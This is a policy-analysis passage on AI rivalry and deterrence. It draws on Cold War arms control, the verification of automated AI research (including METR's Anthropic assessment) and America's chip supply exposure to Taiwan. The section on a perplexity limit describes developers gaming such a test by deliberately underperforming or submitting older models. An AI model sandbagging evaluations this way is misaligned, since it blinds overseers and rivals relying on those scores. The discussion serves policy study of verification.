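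The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best Cold War example of rivals closing off a dangerous form of competition. The United States shut down its only permitted missile defence site in 1976, and neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty lasted. Missile defences needed large radars, which made the treaty easier to verify because such radars take years to build and satellites can photograph them. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to pursue missile defence.

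The treaty did not stop the competition in offensive weapons. American engineers had developed MIRVs partly to get past missile defences, but both countries kept adding them after agreeing to limit those defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against hardening AI projects has a similar purpose, which is to keep each side's projects open to sabotage. The ABM Treaty suggests that rivals can accept such vulnerability for decades if the same rule binds both and they can detect violations early. A company's improved cybersecurity would be harder to detect than a radar the size of a large building.

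### Microelectronics and the second offset strategy

In the late 1970s the United States tried to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies with better technology. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, put microelectronics into guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft. Historians call this the second offset strategy; the first, in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons. The Assault Breaker programme, which began in 1978, developed ways to find and destroy tank columns far behind the front. American forces used many of the resulting technologies against Iraq in 1991.

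The strategy is good evidence for channelling because it directed competition toward conventional weapons and could reduce NATO's reliance on using nuclear weapons first. It also drew on civilian electronics, where the Soviet Union was far behind. Soviet commanders took it seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, warned that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in effectiveness.

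However, better computers and sensors also made it easier to find and hit nuclear forces. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving a warhead's typical miss distance is about as useful as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Green argues in Mahnken's roundtable that the most important American gains of this period came from small improvements to existing technology, mainly more accurate missiles and quieter submarines.

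Some of this competition may have made war less likely. Scott Sagan, another contributor, points out that American advances in tracking submarines pushed Soviet submarines back towards their own coast. From there, their missiles would have taken longer to arrive, giving American bombers more time to escape. Green accepts that competition can have such effects but notes that some Soviet submarines kept patrolling near the United States.

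The same problem continues today. Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are eroding the nuclear stalemate. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the superweapons AI might produce. A state could move closer to that capability just by improving the sensors and software of its ordinary drones.

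### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, interceptors and other systems, many of them based in space, for destroying missiles in flight. Reagan presented it as a way to protect people without threatening anyone, though he acknowledged that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

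Days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. His fear was reasonable even if the shield would let some warheads through. Suppose the Soviet Union had 2,000 warheads and an American shield could stop 80 per cent of those launched. If the Soviet Union attacked first, 400 would get through. If the United States attacked first and destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union could retaliate with only 200, and 40 would get through. The shield would therefore be most useful to a country that planned to strike first.

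SDI also obstructed arms control before anyone knew whether it would work. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on keeping SDI research in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The meeting ended without an agreement.

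The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993 and never built the shield. The Soviet Union did not attack the programme, and Gorbachev later dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December 1987. Deterrence and diplomacy therefore continued despite Soviet alarm. But Reagan's assurances of peaceful intent did not calm Moscow, and an AI rival could have much less time to respond than the Soviet Union had.

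### Space and trade

The space race is the most familiar example of peaceful rivalry, but it began with a military scare. The rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 was designed as an intercontinental missile, so the launch showed Americans that Soviet missiles might soon reach them. Later stages were safer, since the Apollo landings from 1969 to 1972 won prestige without giving the United States a new way to attack. In 1975, American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit. Military satellites also helped each side verify the other's compliance with arms agreements.

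From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to limit sales of strategic goods to communist countries. They could leave much ordinary trade alone, but some civilian products were hard to classify. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. American officials believed that these machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder to find and so affected the nuclear balance.

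### Whether the competition was pointless

Jervis argued in his 1989 book that secure second-strike forces had made most of this competition pointless. More or better weapons could not protect either superpower from destruction, so each could stop worrying about who was ahead. If governments accepted this, crises would be rare and political outcomes would not depend much on the military balance. Jervis knew that governments often behaved otherwise, and he blamed "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary ones.

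Green, Lieber and Press think governments had good reasons to compete. Lieber and Press argue that arsenals have been easier to destroy at some times than at others, so a state that stops improving its forces may lose its ability to retaliate. Green adds that both sides can believe they are defending the status quo, as in Berlin during the Cold War or Taiwan today. A state that wrongly thinks it can win a nuclear war may also have an advantage in a crisis, since it will take risks that a better-informed rival avoids. American officials worried about this, and a 1975 intelligence estimate judged that Soviet leaders probably expected civil defence to help their country survive a nuclear war.

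Green also finds that a state that competes well can reassure its allies and draw its rival's money into fields where the rival is less efficient. In his account, American officials used arms control for the same purpose by limiting the size of arsenals, where they expected the Soviet Union to do better, without restricting their own lead in technology.

Sagan objects that Jervis was recommending a policy, and governments do not prove a recommendation wrong by ignoring it. He would rather ask whether the arms race made an accidental war more likely. Green answers that if Jervis's advice was the only rational course, governments must have rejected it for irrational reasons, but the archives mostly show officials choosing competition deliberately. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, thinks Green has criticised a straw man.

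The evidence on how governments behaved favours Green, Lieber and Press. Mutual vulnerability did not end the arms race, and some of the most intense competition was in weapons that threatened the stalemate. The outcome fits Jervis better, since Green himself believes the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did. Castillo also cites Cold War studies estimating that even limited nuclear attacks would cause tens of millions of casualties on each side.

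The Cold War gives little reason to expect that deterrence under MAIM would make governments relax and invest patiently. American leaders in the 1970s had thousands of warheads and still worried that a technical advance could make them vulnerable, and AI advances much faster than missile guidance did.

### How AI rivalry differs

Nuclear weapons production was easy to tell apart from consumer electronics manufacturing because making plutonium requires reactors and chemical plants that inspectors can recognise. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe contrast this visible, specialised infrastructure with AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected. The closest Cold War parallels to AI are therefore technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as microelectronics and Toshiba's machine tools.

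Under nuclear deterrence, the superpowers threatened to retaliate only against attacks, so each could spend decades designing, testing and deploying new missiles without provoking retaliation. Under a rule like MAIM's, which makes development itself grounds for retaliation, a programme like the Strategic Defense Initiative might have provoked sabotage as well as protests.

A closer precedent, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, is the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. This is only one case, but it suggests that leaders may hesitate to attack a large country's project even when they fear the result.

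Snyder's paradox could be worse under MAIM, because covert hacking could be either ordinary rivalry or a warning against a bid for superintelligence, and the victim might not know which. Cold War proxy wars did not create this confusion, since they were not a way of enforcing nuclear deterrence. If two rival states were confident that neither would risk a wider war, they might hack each other more often, until real warnings became hard to recognise.

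The Cold War danger that applies most directly to AI is accidental escalation. Krepon considers the early years of a nuclear rivalry the most dangerous, because rivals know little about each other's forces and cannot communicate reliably. The superpowers set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but AI rivals have had much less time to learn each other's limits than the superpowers had by 1972.

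### What the record supports

The Cold War shows that two hostile powers can compete for decades without fighting each other directly. But it is only one rivalry, and several of its crises could have ended differently. It also gives little support to the idea that deterrence alone steers competition into harmless fields. The superpowers kept looking for advantages in areas closely tied to the nuclear balance, and they stopped mainly where an agreement limited something both could see, such as missile defence sites.

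They also preferred to compete where they expected to win. Washington left MIRVs out of SALT I while it was ahead, and Beijing could suspect the same motive behind an American proposal to compete in chips. China would have more reason to accept if the agreement also limited something in which the United States leads.

Cold War competition was safest when success did little to help either side win a nuclear war, as with the moon landings. Competition to make advanced AI chips is riskier, because the winner also gains the main input for a bid for superintelligence.

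## Whether rivals can tell national strengthening from a bid for superintelligence

When a rival builds a large datacentre, a government has to judge what it is for. Competition and MAIM are compatible if governments can judge this correctly, because states can then build chips and drones freely while their rivals threaten to sabotage only bids for superintelligence. A government that cannot tell the difference will either tolerate every project, which leaves such bids undeterred, or sabotage ordinary growth that it mistakes for a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable uses, such as datacentres that only run services for consumers.

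Jervis's grid would class AI chips as a technology that looks the same whether its owner's plans are peaceful or threatening. Better monitoring might make up for that, but only if states accept it.

### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, a view they reached by comparing 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it (integration). Inspectors have to look closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

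| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships: limits are possible with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: limits are possible with intrusive inspection | Cyberweapons, drones and AI: the dead zone |

A technology's place in this table can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on open pads, and the superpowers could limit missiles without inspectors. Peaceful and military spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted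 the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants have few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

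In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work, because its inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems.

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an AI system is civilian or military, but MAIM requires rivals to recognize an intelligence recursion, which could be an entirely civilian project. A recursion would also need far more computing power than most users of AI have, so inspectors could concentrate on a few developers and leave hospitals and army bases alone. In that respect, frontier research resembles nuclear technology more than AI as a whole does. The drawback is that those developers hold some of the most valuable secrets in the economy.

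### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections that would make both sides better off. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no inspection meets both requirements.

They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out a discount for delay, a state will keep to an agreement if

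[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects cheating that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the agreement creates, G is what a successful cheater gains, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the agreement ends if the cheating succeeds or is detected.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on speed.

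| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 15% | 65% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 25% | No level is enough |

An intelligence recursion that took years would belong near the top of this table, and one that took weeks near the bottom. More frequent checks help because they leave less time for cheating to succeed between them. The threat of sabotage could also help if it made cheating less likely to succeed.

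Many negotiations have failed because they could not meet the second requirement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. The powers could not limit air forces the same way, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain did not want other countries to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

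Iraq is a more worrying precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even when, as Coe and Vaynman argue, he had nothing to hide. The inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt. A Chinese laboratory that turned inspectors away might likewise be protecting trade secrets rather than hiding an intelligence recursion. This weakens the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that a state which hardens its project and refuses transparency gives ample proof of hostile intentions.

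The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how to reduce the trade-off. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections from the Soviets. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

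Coe and Vaynman argue that reconnaissance satellites made the 1972 missile limits possible, whereas Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to changes in the rockets. States could apply the first explanation to AI by watching datacentres more closely, or the second by making datacentres easier to tell apart, for instance by keeping frontier research in separate, declared buildings.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

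| Sign | What it can tell a rival | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre size and power supply | How much computing a site could hold | Who uses it and for what |
| Chip shipments | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips, and how efficiently developers use them |
| The split between training and running models | Whether a large training run is under way | Whether the running models serve customers or do research |
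| Staff | Who works on what, and which skills a company is hiring | How much of the work AI now does |
| Spending | The scale of a company's plans | The share that goes to automated research |

Satellites make large datacentres hard to hide. Chips could also report their locations by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say this would place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country but not the building.

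They also suggest software that would limit how many chips can work together and stop chips meant for running models from training new ones. This could catch an undeclared training run, but it would be a poor test for a recursion, because automated research consists largely of running models. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work around the clock. From outside, the datacentre running them could look much like one answering customers' questions.

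Spending can be visible to rivals. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments in a filing for its planned sale of shares, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A Chinese analyst can read that figure as easily as an investor can, but it covers everything the company might do with the chips, including projects nobody has planned yet.

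The purpose of a training run is harder to establish, because the same model can serve both national strengthening and a bid for superintelligence. A company might train a model to write software for customers, then use thousands of copies of it to develop its successor.

The share of research that AI has taken over is harder still to estimate, and small errors matter more as that share rises. As a rough model, suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI completes its share almost instantly. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, and ten times as fast if it does 90 per cent. If a spy's estimate of AI's share could be wrong by five percentage points either way, an estimate of 50 per cent would mean a true speed-up of between 1.8 and 2.2 times, while an estimate of 90 per cent would mean one of between 6.7 and 20 times. Chip shortages would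 reduce these figures, but the speed-up would still be most uncertain when the stakes were highest.

### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM could fail because each country would misjudge the other's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and let China pull ahead.

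Arnold thinks chips and datacentres are unreliable signs of progress, since better algorithms can substitute for them. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and it might be spread over many laboratories and worksites. Spying could also cause trouble, because spies who check on a rival's progress can steal its discoveries.

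The DeepSeek example supports only part of this. It shows that intelligence agencies can misjudge how cheaply a follower will catch up, which is less dangerous than failing to notice that a leader is pulling away. Arnold's point about speed is stronger. If governments believe a breakthrough could come within days, waiting for better information may seem riskier than attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for such dangers, and they deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. Law works with deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. If talks failed to clarify an ambiguous limit, the rival would learn from a mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

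In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes another advantage of vagueness. A state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, but a less precise threat might keep it well away.

These are good reasons to think a vague threat can deter, but they are a weaker answer to Arnold, whose concern is whether anyone will know what has happened. A cyberattack that blacks out a city is obvious, even if nobody has said in advance how large an attack would bring retaliation. A court deciding what is reasonable has usually heard evidence from both sides, while a government that suspects a recursion may have only satellite images and a few intercepted messages. If so, an ambiguous limit could discourage some of the investment that the competitiveness measures call for.

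### Automated research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how close developers are to the line is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the evaluators spent 11 weeks on internal data about models, computing, staff and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to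 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

An outsider could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the addition of models that Anthropic had not released. This evidence counts against Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 assumption that commercial incentives would keep breakthroughs fairly public.

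Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. A foreign government can therefore read the conclusion but cannot check most of what supports it. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between governments appears even when a company opens its records to a friendly evaluator in its own country.

It is also unsafe to rely on a company's own summary. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report called a larger speed-up plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Employees' impressions are not much more reliable. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that an internal survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

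Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Early in November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing later that month, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July.

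Anthropic has not yet reached an intelligence recursion, which would require fully autonomous research, but it is getting closer without any government having ordered a bid for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that reading is right, ordinary commercial competition could lead a country into the kind of AI development that MAIM is supposed to deter, and Beijing would have to decide whether to threaten a company for doing what its investors expect.

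### A limit that developers could measure

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

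To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next (in practice, to each word or piece of a word):

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set the lowest score permitted at each stage.

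Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, so it can make a model much better at research without making it much better at predicting text.

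The test's main attraction for a foreign government is that, like the sensor at the missile factory, it could produce a single number without revealing how developers built the model. If neutral testers used the same secret text passages in every country, the results would show roughly how countries' base models compared and how quickly they were improving.

Rivals could not tell from a perplexity score whether the laboratory had submitted its best model. Developers usually want to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want to do worse, perhaps by submitting an older version or deliberately making the model's predictions less precise. Rivals also could not tell from the score how many copies of the model were doing research. Two countries with identical scores could be in very different positions if one used its model to answer customers and the other used it to design a successor.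 A test of the finished model also comes late for MAIM, which aims to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds.

Evaluators are also finding it harder to track the abilities that matter for AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What verification would have to show

To be confident that a rival was only growing stronger, a government would need answers to several questions that no single test covers.

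| What the rival needs to know | What could show it | What the inspected state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any large datacentre is undeclared | Satellite images, power records and chip registers | Little, since much of this is already visible |
| How the owner divides chips between customers, training and research | Tamper-resistant meters on the chips | Business plans |
| Whether people still direct the research | Records of who starts, reviews and stops experiments | Research methods |
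| Whether testers saw the strongest model | A check of the tested model against the datacentre's records | The model itself, if the check is badly designed |

The question about human direction is decisive, but a signature on each experiment would not answer it. If ten people review experiments for eight hours a day and AI systems propose 5,000 a day, each experiment gets less than a minute of human attention. Inspectors could report the ratio of experiments to review time without describing any experiment, although a laboratory could still lower it by having people approve large batches.

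Inspections would also have to be continuous. If research sped up tenfold, an investigation as long as the one at Anthropic would span about two years of progress at the old pace. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could work faster than people, but each government would first have to satisfy itself that the inspecting system had no hidden flaw favouring the other.

Verification may be as difficult politically as it is technically. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that rivals who expect each other to cheat sometimes accept intensive verification, particularly when a change of leaders or social unrest makes the future uncertain. Governments could not count on such conditions arising before the technology arrived.

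They would also have to decide where to set the limit. A ban on only fully autonomous research would leave very little time to react, because in the simple model above, most of the speedup comes from the last few percentage points of automation. A safer limit might apply once AI had doubled the pace of research. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was already at about that point in October 2026, so the United States would have to start by restraining one of its own leading companies.

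## How far domestic chipmaking insures against a Taiwan crisis

Hendrycks and colleagues see domestic fabs as insurance against losing Taiwan. They wrote in 2025 that the world relied on the island alone for high-end AI chips, and that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in the double digits. They expect a war to damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because China has invested heavily in its own chipmaking. They compare domestic fabs to Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for the bomb designed at Los Alamos.

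A fab in Arizona would fully replace one in Taiwan only if the United States could also carry out the steps before and after fabrication. As of December 2026, it could not yet do so for the leading AI processors.

### From a design to a working processor

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD use specialised software, most of it American, to design a processor. They then order a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

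Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, a 30-centimetre disc with a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Much of the coating comes from Japan.

To make a wafer of chips, a fab prints, etches and adds material hundreds of times over several months. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for nearly all the leading AI processors. Each finished wafer holds dozens of large dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing.

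The dies also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. SK hynix and Samsung make most of it in South Korea. Micron is American but has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

In advanced packaging, a plant places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mounts everything on a base that connects to the server. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", and most of its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan. Technicians test the dies before packaging and the whole processor afterwards, because one bad memory stack can spoil an expensive package.

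| Step | What a new American fab changes | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing, since American companies already lead | Little |
| Lithography | Nothing | Machines and spare parts from the Netherlands, coatings from Japan |
| Wafer fabrication | The work moves to the United States | New processes, which TSMC develops in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Nothing | Most of the supply, mainly from South Korea |
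| Advanced packaging | Nothing, until packaging plants open nearby | Most of the capacity, mainly in Taiwan |
| Testing | Some tests on the wafer | Much of the final testing |

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Its dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so an invasion then would have stopped the supply of finished Blackwell processors even if the Arizona fab had kept running.

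### The CHIPS Act projects

America's share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage companies to build in the United States. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects. About 59 per cent of the award money was for the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but had received no final award by June 2026.

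| Company | Award, including loans | Main relevance to AI chips | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Logic chips in Arizona | First fab running; second brought forward from 2028 to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Logic chips and packaging in several states | Ohio fab delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory | First New York fab delayed from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Logic chips in Texas | Missed its original 2024 start |
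| SK hynix | $1.0 billion | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory in Indiana | Planned for 2028 |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Advanced packaging in Arizona | Delayed from 2027 to 2028 |

Companies blamed slow federal funding, a shortage of skilled workers and weak demand for some of the delays. Micron also had to satisfy environmental regulators, because its New York plan involves filling in more than 200 acres of wetland. TSMC, by contrast, brought its second fab forward because customers wanted more AI chips. Demand can therefore speed up construction at least as effectively as a subsidy. A 35 per cent tax credit is also available, but only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

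Intel is the main American alternative to TSMC. In August 2025 the government agreed to turn Intel's awards into a 9.9 per cent stake in the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the deal released Intel from its original construction milestones, so the government lost one way of holding it to a schedule. Intel began making chips in Arizona with its advanced 18A process in 2025, and it has a packaging plant in New Mexico. But Nvidia could not simply send its TSMC designs to Intel after an invasion, because each company's process has its own design rules, and adapting a large processor to a new process can take a year or more.

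Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla at its fab in Texas. The contract gives the fab a major customer, but chips made for Tesla would do little to help AI laboratories that depend on Nvidia.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has mass-produced chips since late 2024 on N4, a 4-nanometre-class process. Smaller numbers generally mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. The second fab's building is complete, but engineers still have to install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently.

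| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| N3 | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | Nearly 5 years |
| N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) | Around 4 years |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | Unknown |

*TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same target for N3. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third fab is due to receive its equipment in September 2027.

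The lag is less serious for AI because AI processors do not always use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a version of the 4-nanometre process, which Arizona already has. Its next generation, Rubin, uses N3, so Arizona will be about one generation of AI processors behind until its second fab opens. Taiwan, meanwhile, is moving ahead with the newer N2 process. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reports that one N2 plant there had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July, and *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that shipments of N2 chips grew again in the third quarter.

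President Trump broke ground on TSMC's latest expansion in December, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). He put the investment at $365 billion, but the company said it was still $265 billion. The $265 billion already included the extra $100 billion that the Commerce Department had announced in July. At that time NIST, the department's standards agency, counted 12 planned fabs and packaging plants. TSMC lists six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre under its current plans, with several more to follow. The fifth fab has no production date.

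Taiwan will also remain central to chipmaking for years. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. TSMC is considering a site in Texas too.

Packaging is the weakest part of America's insurance against a Taiwan crisis. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) reports that TSMC began building its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and wants to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029. Amkor's plant should open in 2028. If war broke out before these plants were running, Arizona could keep making advanced dies, but American companies would have few ways to turn them into finished AI processors.

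### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced logic chips. The tariff targets AI processors by their performance and memory bandwidth but exempts those for American datacentres, the main buyers (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). As a result, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid, according to Hsiao (2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*).

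This exemption keeps AI computing cheaper but weakens the incentive to buy American chips. The Commerce Department was due to complete a review of it by 1 July and had published nothing by late August. An industry association representing technology companies that would pay the tariff estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy about $90 billion a year. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

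The January 2026 investment agreement between the United States and Taiwan rewards such commitments. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly, and Taiwan's government will provide credit guarantees for up to $250 billion more. The U.S. Department of Commerce says that a Taiwanese company building a fab in America may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. The limit falls to 1.5 times after completion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Cut Tariffs on Imports from Taiwan* (2026). A company building a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month tariff-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to keep starting new fabs.

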